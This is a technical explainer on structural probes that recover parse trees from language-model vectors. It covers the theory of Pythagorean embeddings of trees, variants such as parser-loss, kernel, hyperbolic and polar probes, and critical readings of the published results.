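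The proof uses a star, which is a root with *k* children and no other nodes. With the root at zero, the children are vectors v₁ to vₖ of length 1. Any two children are two edges apart, so the distance between their vectors must be 2^(1/p). When *p* is below 2, this is more than √2, so every pair must be more than 90 degrees apart. The squared length of v₁ + … + vₖ can't be negative, and it equals *k* plus the dot products of all ordered pairs, so the average dot product is at least −1/(k − 1). Some pair must then be no further apart than √(2 + 2/(k − 1)). This limit falls towards √2 as *k* grows, so for large enough *k* it is less than 2^(1/p), and the required vectors can't exist.

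For *p* = 1.5, the children must be 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.587 apart. Four children can all be this far from one another, but five can be at most √2.5 ≈ 1.581 apart, so a star with five children has no embedding. For *p* = 1.9, the smallest star the argument rules out has 28 children. Few words have 28 dependents, so for ordinary sentences this proof is much weaker against 1.9 than against 1. Every finite tree has an embedding for some power slightly below 2, because the points of its Pythagorean embedding use the maximum number of dimensions, which leaves room to adjust all the distances a little. But 2 is the smallest power that works for all trees.

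Powers above 2 also work for every tree. Coenen and colleagues take this from Schoenberg's *On certain metric spaces arising from euclidean spaces* (1937), which shows that if a set of distances has a power-*p* embedding, it has one for every larger power. But they know of no simple way to describe the shape of these embeddings. With *p* = 3, two children of the same word would have to be about 78 degrees apart, and a step from a word to its dependent would have to point slightly back towards the previous word. The directions would all depend on one another, whereas with *p* = 2 a new word only needs a step perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

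Schoenberg's work also gives a general test for squared distances. *Distance covariance in metric spaces* (2011) states it as an equivalence: a set of distances *d* equals the squared distances between some points exactly when it is of negative type. This means that for any numbers *c* attached to the items and adding up to zero,

Σₓ,ᵧ cₓ cᵧ d(x, y) ≤ 0

We can check this for a tree one edge at a time. Removing an edge splits the tree into two parts. If the numbers in one part add up to *C*, those in the other add up to −*C*. The edge counts once towards the distance between each pair of nodes it separates, so it adds 2 × *C* × (−*C*) = −2*C*² to the sum. This is never positive, so the total over all the edges can't be positive either. The argument proves again that every tree has a Pythagorean embedding, though it doesn't give the positions of the points. Coenen and colleagues note that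 Maehara (2013), in *Euclidean embeddings of finite metric spaces*, independently proved versions of their results on powers 2 and below.

### How many words fit

The construction uses one direction for each edge, so a sentence of *n* words takes up *n* − 1 dimensions, or 19 for a 20-word sentence. Layer and Rhodes prove that no Pythagorean embedding can use fewer, because each word at the end of a branch has a step that no other word shares and so lies outside the space that the others span.

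A probe matrix with 64 rows can therefore hold the exact tree of at most 65 words, which is enough for the 5-to-50-word sentences over which Hewitt and Manning average their correlations. But a direction that separates *milk* from *drank* in this sentence has to mark a different edge in the next, and the theorem doesn't determine whether the direction can be interpreted as the same feature in both.

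Hewitt and Manning found that UUAS stops improving at 64 or 128 dimensions. Comparing this plateau with the count above doesn't show how closely the model approaches the ideal, because UUAS doesn't require exact distances, and good trees can fit into far fewer dimensions than exact ones. In the plane placement above, linked words are 1 apart in ordinary distance, while the closest unlinked words, such as *She* and *apples*, are √2 apart. The minimum spanning tree therefore recovers all five edges from two dimensions, although an exact Pythagorean embedding of these six words needs five.

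### Random steps are nearly enough

Each new step in the construction must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, but Coenen and colleagues show that random steps nearly work. In a random branch embedding, the root is again at zero and each word is at its head's position plus a step, except that each of the step's *d* entries comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. When *d* is large, these steps have length close to 1 and are almost perpendicular to one another. The dot product of two of them is typically about 1/√*d* in size, which is 0.125 for *d* = 64 and 0.03 for *d* = 1,024.

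Their theorem says that for two words at tree distance *m*, the squared distance in a random branch embedding has mean *m* and standard deviation √(m/2k). The mean is correct, but the standard deviation looks like an error. The symbol *k* does not appear in the theorem's setting, where the dimension is *d*, and the proof leads to another formula:

1. The difference between the two positions is a sum of *m* random steps, some with a minus sign. Each of its *d* entries is therefore normal with mean 0 and variance *m*/*d*.
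2. The squared distance is the sum of the squares of these entries. The square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance *s* has mean *s* and variance 2*s*².
3. Over *d* entries, the mean is *d* × *m*/*d* = *m*, and the variance is *d* × 2(*m*/*d*)² = 2*m*²/*d*.

The standard deviation is therefore *m*√(2/*d*), which gives the following values.

| Tree distance *m* | Standard deviation, *d* = 64 | Standard deviation, *d* = 1,024 |
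|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.41 | 0.35 |

The error is a constant proportion of the tree distance, about 18% in 64 dimensions and 4% in 1,024. If *k* in the printed formula stands for the dimension, the formula gives an error of 0.18 for words four edges apart in 64 dimensions, but that accuracy requires 1,024 dimensions. The main claim still holds, since the error shrinks as the dimension grows. In a 64-dimensional probe space, a random branch embedding would be fairly rough, especially for words far apart, but it would still separate most linked pairs from most pairs two edges apart.

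Random branching is appealing because placing a word requires only what Coenen and colleagues call "local" information, which is its head's position and a random step of its own. The companion note describes a gradual version that starts with all the words in random places, gives each one a fixed random step, then repeatedly moves each word closer to its head's position plus that step. The positions approach a Pythagorean embedding without any plan for the whole tree. A transformer also updates its vectors in stages, so it might do something similar. But the procedure assumes that each word already has the right head, which a language model would have to identify first.

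### How BERT's trees depart from the ideal

To compare BERT with these ideal shapes, Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's probe matrix to the layer 16 vectors of BERT-large for Penn Treebank sentences. They flattened the resulting points to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the points vary most. For the sentence "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels", the picture looks much like flattened versions of the exact embedding and of random branch embeddings, and unlike words placed entirely at random. This resemblance adds little evidence beyond the probe's scores, because the matrix was trained to get the squared distances right, and any points with approximately the right squared distances must have approximately the ideal shape.

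In the pictures, prepositions often lie closer than expected to words they relate to, such as *of* to *part* and *sale*, while linked nouns often lie further apart. Coenen and colleagues averaged the edge lengths for each type of relation over a set of Penn Treebank sentences. The averages ran from about 1.2 to about 2.5, whereas the ideal is 1 for every edge. (The chart's caption calls these squared lengths, but the text calls them distances.) The shortest included the links from a verb to its particle, as in *give up*, and to the verb of an adverbial clause. The longest included the links within fixed multiword expressions and between a passive verb and its auxiliary, as in *was sold*.

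Random branching would not produce this pattern. It makes individual edges too long or too short by chance, but over many edges of one type the errors would cancel and every average would be close to 1. The differences between relations must therefore have a systematic source. The companion note suggests two, one of which is that the distances also reflect something other than syntax, such as linear distance. The extremes don't fit that explanation well if greater linear distance makes edges longer, because a passive auxiliary is usually next to its verb and an adverbial clause's verb is often several words from the main verb.

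The other suggestion is that BERT represents a weighted tree, in which some relations have longer edges than others. A weighted tree also has an exact Pythagorean embedding, so uneven edges are compatible with the theory. But they alone would not explain the probe's parsing errors, which leave BERT-large's UUAS at 81.7 at this layer. The distance between two unlinked words in a weighted tree is the sum of the edge lengths between them, which is more than any one of those lengths, so the minimum spanning tree would still recover every link. A more direct test would check whether distances over longer paths equal the sums of the edge lengths along them, which averages by relation can't show.

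### What the theorem leaves unexplained

The theorem shows that squared distance is a natural format for a tree, but it doesn't explain why a model would use that format. Coenen and colleagues say only that it "may" explain the form that Hewitt and Manning found. The theorem holds for every tree, including wrong parses and a chain that links each word to the next, so it can't explain why BERT's distances should follow the grammatical tree. Stanford NLP's example of the chef who went to the store suggests why a model that predicts words would benefit from knowing the grammar, but the model could record the grammar in many ways. For instance, it could store a pointer from each word to its head without setting any particular distance between words that are far apart in the tree.

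GPT-type models face a further obstacle because they read from left to right, and parts of a sentence's tree sometimes depend on later words. In "The old man left", *the* and *old* both attach to *man*, so they are two edges apart. In "The old man the boats", where *old* is a noun and *man* a verb, *the* attaches directly to *old*, so they are one edge apart. The model gives *the* and *old* the same vectors in both sentences, so the distance between them can't match both trees, however the model was trained.

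A full explanation would derive the geometry from the text. *Symmetries in language statistics* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different pattern, in words for events or places whose chance of occurring together depends only on how far apart they are in time or space. It shows that models trained on such statistics arrange the words' vectors in waves, which produce circles and loops, and predicts the frequency and amplitude of each wave. The theorem on trees describes the shape that the vectors must have if their squared distances match the distances in the tree, but it doesn't derive that shape from language statistics or explain why training should bring the vectors close to it.

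## Changing the loss, the space or the target tree

Hewitt and Manning trained their probe to match every distance in the tree, measured distance in ordinary Euclidean space, and took their trees from one annotation scheme. Other researchers have since varied each of these choices while keeping the language model's vectors fixed. Any change in score therefore comes from the probe or the trees, and it takes a separate argument to show whether the change also reveals something about the vectors.

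### The same map with a parser's loss

In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), researchers trained the same matrix *B* with two different losses. One was Hewitt and Manning's distance loss. The other comes from the structured perceptron, an established type of parser, and for each sentence it is

(total length of the true tree's edges) − (total length of the minimum spanning tree's edges)

where *B* determines the lengths. In the invented table for the example sentence, the true edges add up to 5.2. The spanning tree, which wrongly attaches *drank* to *apples*, adds up to 5.1, so the loss is 0.1. Training can remove it by moving *drank* closer to *ate* or further from *apples*, and no other pair contributes. The distance loss, by contrast, counts the errors on all fifteen pairs.

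The parser's loss does not fix most distances, because the parser can recover the tree as long as linked words are closer together than unlinked ones. Suppose *B* put every linked pair at a squared distance of 1 and every other pair at 1.1. The spanning tree would be correct and the loss would be zero, even though *She* would be as far from *apples*, two edges away, as from *milk*, three edges away.

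The researchers tested both versions on the last layer of multilingual BERT, which was trained on text in about a hundred languages, using Universal Dependencies trees for nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. When the researchers replaced each version's distances with the number of edges between words in its predicted tree, the gap in correlation almost disappeared, with a mean difference of 0.0006 in the parser's favour. The parser thus found more of the true links in most languages but did not capture the overall shape of the trees any better. One wrong link near the root changes the distances between many pairs of words, which may be why the parser's remaining errors lowered its distance correlation so much.

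The researchers argue that anyone who introduces a new measure should show why it matters. They see no reason to prefer distance correlation to UUAS, which parsing researchers know well, and they tentatively recommend UUAS. On that measure, the structural probe had missed syntax that the same kind of matrix could extract from BERT. They conclude that a good syntactic probe will look much like a parser.

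The argument for the structural probe is that it tests a geometric claim. The near-and-far arrangement above would score a perfect UUAS without having the geometry of a tree, so UUAS can't show that squared distances follow the parse. A reviewer of the paper raised a related objection, that a loss with the tree built in can't show whether the probe discovered trees "organically". The researchers replied that the structural probe trains on the same trees, converted into distances. They are right that the supervision is the same, but the two losses constrain the vectors differently. The parser is better for finding out how many edges a linear map can recover, and distance correlation is better for measuring whether the tree's longer distances are also present.

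Another weakness of UUAS is that it averages over every type of relation. Vigneaux and colleagues scored each type separately and found important differences between them, so two probes with the same UUAS may have recovered different parts of the grammar.

### A rotation and a scaling

*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) changes how the matrix is written. Any matrix *B* is the product of a rotation *V*ᵀ, a diagonal matrix that stretches or shrinks each axis, and another rotation *U* (either rotation may include a reflection). Since rotating points doesn't alter the distances between them, *U* cancels, and the probe becomes

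d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖s ⊙ Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where *s* lists the stretching factors and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This can represent exactly the same distances as a square matrix *B*, so no gain in score could point to a new geometry. None appeared. On BERT-large, with sentences from the English Web Treebank, the distance correlation was 0.842, against 0.843 for the standard probe, and at layer 15 the UUAS was 82.5 against 82.3.

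Writing the probe as a rotation and a list of stretching factors makes it easier to inspect. The researchers trained one shared rotation for several tasks at once, with a separate list of stretching factors for each, and counted the axes used for each task. The tasks included predicting a word's position in the sentence and its place in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns and verbs from general to specific. At layer 16, tree distance used 126 axes and depth used 62, of which 48 were the same. This overlap would be expected if a single set of points nearly satisfied both probes, as the Pythagorean embedding does. Distances between word positions used 70 axes and shared 23 with tree distance, while the WordNet tasks shared none with either syntactic task. In this layer, the probe therefore reads tree distance from directions perpendicular to those it uses for WordNet's hierarchy. The researchers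 limit the finding to these two sets of annotations, since other ways of describing meaning or syntax might overlap.

### The kernel probe

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked why a probe should be linear at all. A neural network would have many more weights than *B*, which would make the comparison unfair, so they used kernels. A kernel κ is a function of two vectors that equals their dot product after some non-linear map. It gives the distance after that map without anyone having to compute the map:

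d(x, y)² = κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, y) + κ(y, y)

With κ(x, y) = (Bx)ᵀ(By), this is the ordinary structural probe. The radial-basis function (RBF) kernel is κ(x, y) = exp(−‖Bx − By‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets a scale, and it gives

d(x, y)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖Bx − By‖² / 2σ²)

Both probes have the same number of weights. White and colleagues trained them on multilingual BERT's last layer, using up to 12,000 Universal Dependencies sentences per language.

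| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | Distance Spearman, linear | Distance Spearman, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The RBF kernel raised UUAS in all six languages, and each gain was statistically significant. A polynomial kernel lowered it in four of the six, and a sigmoid kernel lowered it in all of them. White and colleagues infer that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly, in a form that suits the RBF kernel. They note that the kernel resembles attention, which weights words by an exponential of the dot product between their transformed vectors. If all the transformed vectors have length 1, the RBF kernel is also an exponential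 of their dot product, up to a constant factor. The resemblance is loose, because attention transforms the two words with different matrices and the kernel uses the same one for both.

The RBF probe's formula doesn't support the inference about non-linear encoding. The probe applies an increasing function to the ordinary squared distance ‖Bx − By‖², so for the same *B* it ranks word pairs in the same order as the linear formula. UUAS and the Spearman correlation depend only on this order. After training, one could delete the exponential, keep *B*, and get the same trees and correlations from a linear structural probe, so a linear map can recover whatever syntax the RBF probe found.

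The exponential changes which *B* the training finds. The RBF squared distance can never reach 2, so the probe cannot match the distance of a pair four or nine edges apart, and the gradient for such pairs shrinks towards zero. White and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation for why their probe did better on UUAS than on correlation. The kernel makes training concentrate on pairs of words that are close together, as the parser's loss does, so judged by these two measures it amounts to a change of loss rather than of space.

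### The hyperbolic probe

Hyperbolic space differs from Euclidean space in how much room it has. The volume of a Euclidean ball grows as a power of its radius, whereas in hyperbolic space it grows exponentially, as the number of nodes does in a tree that keeps branching. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, suggested that such a space might suit parse trees better. Their probe uses the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1, in which distances grow without limit towards the edge. It places each word in two steps:

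p = exp₀(Ph), q = Q ⊗ p

Here *P* is a matrix that maps the word vector into 64 dimensions, and exp₀ bends that flat space into the ball by sending a vector *v* to a point in the same direction at radius tanh‖v‖. *Q* is another matrix, and ⊗ is the ball's version of matrix multiplication. The distance between two points is

d(x, y) = 2 tanh⁻¹ ‖−x ⊕ y‖

where ⊕ is the ball's version of addition. Chen and colleagues trained the square of this distance to match the tree distance, with Hewitt and Manning's loss and Penn Treebank data.

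| Vectors | UUAS, Euclidean | UUAS, hyperbolic | Distance Spearman, Euclidean | Distance Spearman, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 45.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

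Unlike the parser and the RBF kernel, this probe improved both measures on ELMo layer 1 and on BERT. It did especially well with few dimensions, on long sentences and on relations that usually span many words. Chen and colleagues also varied the curvature, which measures how far a space departs from flatness. Scores were best at a curvature of about −1 and approached those of the Euclidean probe as the curvature moved towards zero. This is good evidence that curvature helps the probe fit tree distances.

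Chen and colleagues argue that the probe is more sensitive to syntax, not better at parsing, because its scores on the two baselines did not rise. But no change of geometry could have raised those scores much, since repeated words share a vector in layer 0 and therefore sit at the same point in any space. The lack of improvement on the baselines rules out a probe that learns to parse by itself, but the probe may still be fitting a neater tree to whatever information it receives.

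Chen and colleagues also put a small recurrent network in front of each probe, so that the probe could combine information from different words. With training on distance and depth together, the Euclidean probe reached a UUAS of 68.4 on ELMo's layer 0 and the hyperbolic probe reached 74.1. Without the network, both had scored about 20. Layer 0 contains no parse trees, so the probes must have learned this grammar from their own training sentences. The hyperbolic probe's advantage can therefore arise independently of a language model's geometry. On ELMo's layer 1, with the same network, the two probes were level.

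The depth scores raise a further doubt. Chen and colleagues remark that *Q* is redundant in theory and that they kept it for numerical stability. Applying it inside the ball is the same as applying it before the bending, so q = exp₀(QPh). A point exp₀(v) lies at a hyperbolic distance of 2‖v‖ from the centre, so the depth probe computes

d(q, 0)² = 4‖QPh‖²

which is exactly Hewitt and Manning's depth probe with B = 2QP. The curvature has no effect on it. Yet for BERT-base the share of roots it identified rose from 88.0% to 91.3%, and for BERT-large it rose by about 1.7 points. Those gains must come from the way the two probes were trained, and the Euclidean scores in the comparison are identical to the ones Hewitt and Manning published in 2019. When Chen and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on distance and depth together, the hyperbolic probe still led on UUAS by 4.4 points for BERT-base,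 so training differences probably don't account for the whole gain in distance.

The theoretical motive for using hyperbolic space is also weaker than it looks, because Euclidean space has trouble representing trees only under plain distance, and the structural probe uses squared distance. Chen and colleagues say that they cannot conclude that BERT's syntactic subspace is hyperbolic. Their experiments compare two ways of measuring the same vectors, and one may give a closer fit only because it handles irregularities in BERT's distances better.

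*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for tree-like distances without training anything, in ten models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues took four tokens at a time, paired them up in the three possible ways, and added the two distances in each pairing. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. They define δ as half the difference between these sums and divide it by the largest distance in the set, so 0 means perfectly tree-like. They report that the middle layers, where structural probes usually do best, are the least tree-like, with medians of about 0.995 for Qwen2.5-7B, and that the final layer falls to between 0.55 and 0.68.

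These values can't be right as defined, because the formula gives at most about 0.29 for points in Euclidean space (the value for the corners of a square), and every median reported for that model is higher. Unless the numbers were calculated differently, they are weak evidence about curvature. Even correct values would describe the whole vectors, where grammar is only one influence on distance, rather than the part that a structural probe selects.

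### Two ways to draw the tree

The target tree depends on the annotation scheme. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly. In "She drank from a cup", *cup* hangs from *drank* and *from* hangs from *cup*. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) often makes function words heads, so *from* hangs from *drank* and *cup* hangs from *from*. The distance between *drank* and *cup* is therefore 1 in UD and 2 in SUD.

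*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) trained probes on both kinds of tree in 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo model for each language. It combined the distance and depth probes by allowing links only from a shallower word to a deeper one, then choosing the best tree made of such links. It scored the trees by the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the share of words that receive the correct head.

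BERT's vectors fitted UD better than SUD, by 3 points of UAS at layer 7 and by 4 points for a weighted average of all layers, but languages differed widely. Italian and Japanese favoured UD by 10 points or more in some layers, whereas Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish favoured SUD, mostly in the lowest and highest layers. Hewitt and Manning had expected distance probes to be fairly insensitive to disputes about heads. The average gap is small enough to be compatible with that expectation, but the gap in Japanese is too large.

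The researchers traced most of the difference to the shape of the trees. SUD's chains through function words make its trees taller: the longest path from the root averages 5.91 edges in SUD and 4.20 in UD. In Japanese, which has many function words, the averages are 8.18 and 4.40. In Korean, where the treebank often merges function words into the words they accompany, they are 4.07 and 3.86. Across languages, the extra height of SUD trees correlated with UD's lead at 0.82. The two schemes did equally well on sentences of up to ten words, and SUD fell behind as sentences grew longer.

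Cutting every treebank to 3,664 sentences, the size of the smallest, left the gap between UD and SUD almost unchanged, so treebank size explains little of it. A full parser built on BERT and trained on the trees reached a UAS of 89.9 on UD and 89.6 on SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant. SUD trees are therefore harder to recover with a linear map and a distance, but not harder to learn from BERT in general.

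This limits what we can conclude from a better fit to UD. The SUD treebanks in the study were converted from the UD ones, so both contain much the same information about which words belong together. The result shows that distances in BERT correspond more closely to a flat tree that links content words than to a taller one. It doesn't show whether BERT treats a preposition as the head of its phrase. A model could fully represent the relation between *drank*, *from* and *cup* and still score higher under UD because the probe handles shallow trees better.

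### Distances beyond the training trees

Chen and Chin (2026) kept UD as the training target and tested whether the probe's errors fit the Minimalist Program, the approach to grammar associated with Noam Chomsky. In this approach, a sentence is built in stages called phases. Once a phase is complete, later grammatical operations can reach only its edge. UD trees contain no phases, so a probe fitted to UD is not directly trained to reflect them.

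The 13 models were the ones whose probes scored between 56 and 67 on UUAS. Chen and Chin applied these probes, without further training, to 1,000 sets of three questions such as:

- "What did she see him eat?" (bare)
- "What did she expect him to eat?" (infinitival)
- "What did she think he ate?" (finite)

In the intended UD parse, the pronoun and the last verb are one edge apart in all three constructions. Chen and Chin's phase analysis distinguishes the three. The bare clause has no phase boundary between the two words. The infinitival clause has one, which should push them apart. The finite clause has the same boundary, but both words are also inside a complete clause that is itself a phase, which should draw them together.

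In all 13 models, at most layers, the probe distance between pronoun and verb was longer in infinitival questions than in bare ones, and shorter in finite questions. The differences were typically 0.1 to 0.3, on a baseline that Chen and Chin put at about 2 to 3. Several simpler explanations don't account for the shorter distance in finite questions. UD distance predicts no change. Linear distance also predicts none, because the two words are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate". If extra clause structure always added distance, the finite pair would be no closer than the bare one.

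The longer infinitival distance is less surprising. The word *to* stands between the pronoun and the verb, and Chen and Chin acknowledge another analysis in which *him* attaches to *expect* and is two edges from *eat*. They checked their intended distances with an automatic parser, and this one was constant in 98.8% of the sets. The parser's annotation scheme differs from that of the treebank used to train the probes, but Chen and Chin argue that the two schemes agree on the links that matter here.

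As a control, they held the main verb fixed and compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". The infinitival distance was again longer in every model, so the choice of main verb can't fully explain the difference. But the two sentences still differ in *to*, the form of the pronoun and tense.

Chen and Chin therefore intervened inside the models. They ran a model on one question and, in an early layer, replaced the main verb's vector with the one from a matching question with another type of verb, such as *think* instead of *expect*. The words of the question stayed the same, so any change in the probe distances had to come from the altered vector. They predicted that a finite verb such as *think* would increase the distance between *what* and the pronoun and reduce the distance between the pronoun and the last verb, and that an infinitival verb would do the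 reverse. All four changes went the predicted way in 8 of the 13 models. Swaps between verbs of the same type had no consistent effect. In Qwen-3-4B, putting a finite verb into an infinitival question increased the distance between the pronoun and the last verb by 0.35 instead of reducing it. Chen and Chin suspect that the model relies there on surface cues such as length.

The intervention shows that information about the main verb affects the probe's distances for later words, even when UD distance does not change. The evidence for a link to phases is weaker, because a verb like *think* also signals that a tensed clause will follow, a distinction found in any theory of grammar. Phase theory also needs the added assumption that words inside the same completed phase have more similar vectors, and it doesn't determine whether this similarity outweighs the separating effect of the boundary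 between them. The same two effects could therefore also have explained a longer distance in the finite case than in the bare one. A sharper test would need sentences in which phases and clause type predict different distances, and Chen and Chin suggest looking beyond English, for example at languages in which the finite verb moves to the front of the clause.

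## How the type and direction of a relation are read

"Dogs chase cats" and "Cats chase dogs" describe opposite events, but their parse trees have the same distances and depths. In both, each noun is one edge from *chase* and two edges from the other noun, and the verb has depth 0 while both nouns have depth 1. Even perfect distance and depth probes therefore could not show who chased whom. The sentences differ in the types of these relations, since *dogs* is the subject of *chase* in the first and its object in the second.

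Distances leave some room for this information, because they don't change when the points of a sentence rotate, reflect or shift. The following positions give the correct squared distances for both sentences:

| | chase | dogs | cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs chase cats" | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| "Cats chase dogs" | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The step from *dogs* to *chase* is (1, 0) in the first sentence and (0, 1) in the second. If the step from a subject to its verb were always (1, 0), and the step from an object to its verb always (0, 1), the direction of each step would show who chased whom.

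### Edge vectors in multilingual BERT

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning looked for regularities in these steps. They trained distance probes on multilingual BERT with Universal Dependencies trees in eleven languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Finnish and Spanish. The training used the shape of the trees but not the types of the relations. They also tested each probe on languages it had not been trained on. The table gives averages over the eleven languages.

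| Probe | UUAS | Distance Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the test language | 76.8 | 0.82 |
| Trained on all eleven languages | 74.1 | 0.80 |
| Trained on the ten other languages | 70.4 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the best single other language | 68.5 | 0.78 |
| Random attention layers, trained on the test language | 52.9 | 0.65 |
| Left-to-right chain (no vectors) | 47.9 | 0.55 |

The random model is multilingual BERT with its trained input embeddings but random weights in its attention layers. Hewitt and Manning's table had no baseline of this kind for BERT. In English, the random model's UUAS is 57.4, compared with 80.1 for the trained model.

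A probe recovers most of a language's links even when it wasn't trained on that language, so multilingual BERT must represent the trees of different languages in partly the same directions. The sharing is weakest for Chinese, where a probe trained on the other ten languages scores 51.3, against 66.3 for a probe trained on Chinese and 44.2 for the chain. Chi and colleagues could not rule out that some of the transfer comes from word pieces that languages share. Word order doesn't seem to matter much, at least for adjectives. Probes trained on languages that almost always put the adjective before the noun found 86% of the French links where the adjective comes after the noun and 84% of those where it comes before.

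Chi and colleagues then computed the edge vector B(h_head − h_dependent) for 100,000 links from all the languages, using a 32-dimensional probe space. They plotted the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but distorts longer distances. The vectors formed clusters that largely matched the relation types of Universal Dependencies, with subjects separate from direct objects. Links of the same type from different languages usually fell into the same cluster. The probe can't have learned these types in training, because the distance loss pushes every edge towards length 1 whatever its type.

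Some of the clusters departed from the annotation:

- Adjectives before the noun and adjectives after it formed separate clusters, although Universal Dependencies gives them one label.
- Determiners split into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives.
- Indirect objects joined direct objects.
- Phrases such as *in the garden* in "She ate in the garden" tended to join the subjects if they stood near the start of the sentence, and the objects otherwise.

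The determiners split according to which word is the dependent, and the last pattern reflects word order, so the clusters don't reflect grammatical relations alone.

Chi and colleagues also used principal component analysis instead of the probe to reduce the edge vectors to 32 dimensions before applying t-SNE. The main clusters remained, so much of the pattern is already present in the unmapped vectors. But subjects and objects now overlapped, and adjectives after the noun split up by language. The probe therefore helps most in telling subjects from objects, as in "Dogs chase cats". In the model with random attention layers, the clusters mostly formed around single words, such as one for English *for* and another for French *pour*.

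These results are visual, and Chi and colleagues did not measure how well the clusters agree with the labels. Edges of one type can also form a t-SNE cluster without all being parallel. Principal component analysis preserves directions better than t-SNE, but when Chi and colleagues used it for the final step to two dimensions, they saw no clear pattern.

### Reading the type from a single word

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, recovered relation types without edge vectors. Their probe, DepProbe, combines a distance probe on layer 6 of multilingual BERT with a linear classifier on layer 7 that predicts the type of each word's link to its head. Each word has only one head, so the type can be treated as a label on the dependent, such as "subject" for *dogs*. DepProbe starts from the word the classifier scores as most likely to be the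 root, then repeatedly attaches the closest remaining word to the tree, so every link points away from the root. Over 13 languages, it found the right head for 67% of words on average, and both the right head and the right type for 60%. A full parser reached 91% and 88%, but training it adjusted 183 million weights, including all of BERT's, compared with 127,000 for DepProbe. The classifier did well on relations that involve a small, fixed set of words, such as articles, and fell furthest behind on rare relations and links between clauses. It also identified subjects and, less reliably, objects. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues take this as a sign of information that depends on context, since a noun's word class doesn't determine its role.

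### The polar probe

Polar coordinates specify a point by a distance and a direction. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* introduces the polar probe, a structural probe that uses the distance between two word vectors to decide whether the words are linked, and the direction from one vector to the other to find the link's type and which word is its head. Training adjusts a single matrix *B* for both purposes.

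For a link *e*, the edge vector is

vₑ = B(h_head − h_dependent)

The angular part of the loss compares these vectors with one another:

L_A = (1/|Ω|) Σₑ,ₑ′ ( cos(vₑ, vₑ′) − same(e, e′) )²

Here Ω is a set of links from the training sentences. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The function same(e, e′) is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore smallest when all subject links point in the same direction and are perpendicular to all object links. Two subject links with a cosine of 0.8 add 0.04 to the sum, and a subject link and an object link with a cosine of 0.3 add 0.09. Two subject links that point in opposite directions add 4, the largest possible penalty.

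Because of that penalty, the subtraction between head and dependent has to run in the same direction for every link. If it followed word order, the subject link in "Away ran the dogs" would point the opposite way from the one in "The dogs ran away". The formula in the 2024 paper leaves this implicit. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, includes a factor of 1 or −1 that gives each edge vector the correct direction.

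The distance loss compares words only within a sentence, while the angular loss also compares links from different sentences. A subject link must therefore point in the same direction everywhere, even when one sentence has two subject links that exact tree distances would require to be perpendicular. The full loss is

L = L_S + λL_A

where L_S is the distance loss and λ sets the weight of the angular part. The researchers set λ to 10.

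After training, the researchers add up all the edge vectors of each type to get one prototype vector per type. Only its direction matters, so it makes no difference whether they use the sum or the average. To parse a new sentence, the probe first needs the undirected tree, which comes from the distances as before. For each link between two words *i* and *j*, the researchers then take three steps:

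1. They compute B(hᵢ − hⱼ), without knowing which word is the head.
2. They calculate its cosine with every prototype and choose the type for which the cosine is furthest from zero, whether positive or negative.
3. If that cosine is positive, word *i* is the head. If it is negative, word *j* is the head.

Suppose the subject prototype is (1, 0) and the object prototype is (0, 1). With the positions given above for "Dogs chase cats", subtracting *chase* from *dogs* gives (−1, 0). This vector has a cosine of −1 with the subject prototype and 0 with the object prototype, so the relation is subject, and the negative sign means that the second word, *chase*, is the head. In "Cats chase dogs", the same subtraction gives (0, −1), so *dogs* is the object and *chase* is still the head.

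The second step ignores the sign, so it would confuse two types whose prototypes pointed in opposite directions. Making different types perpendicular prevents this.

### What the polar probe recovers

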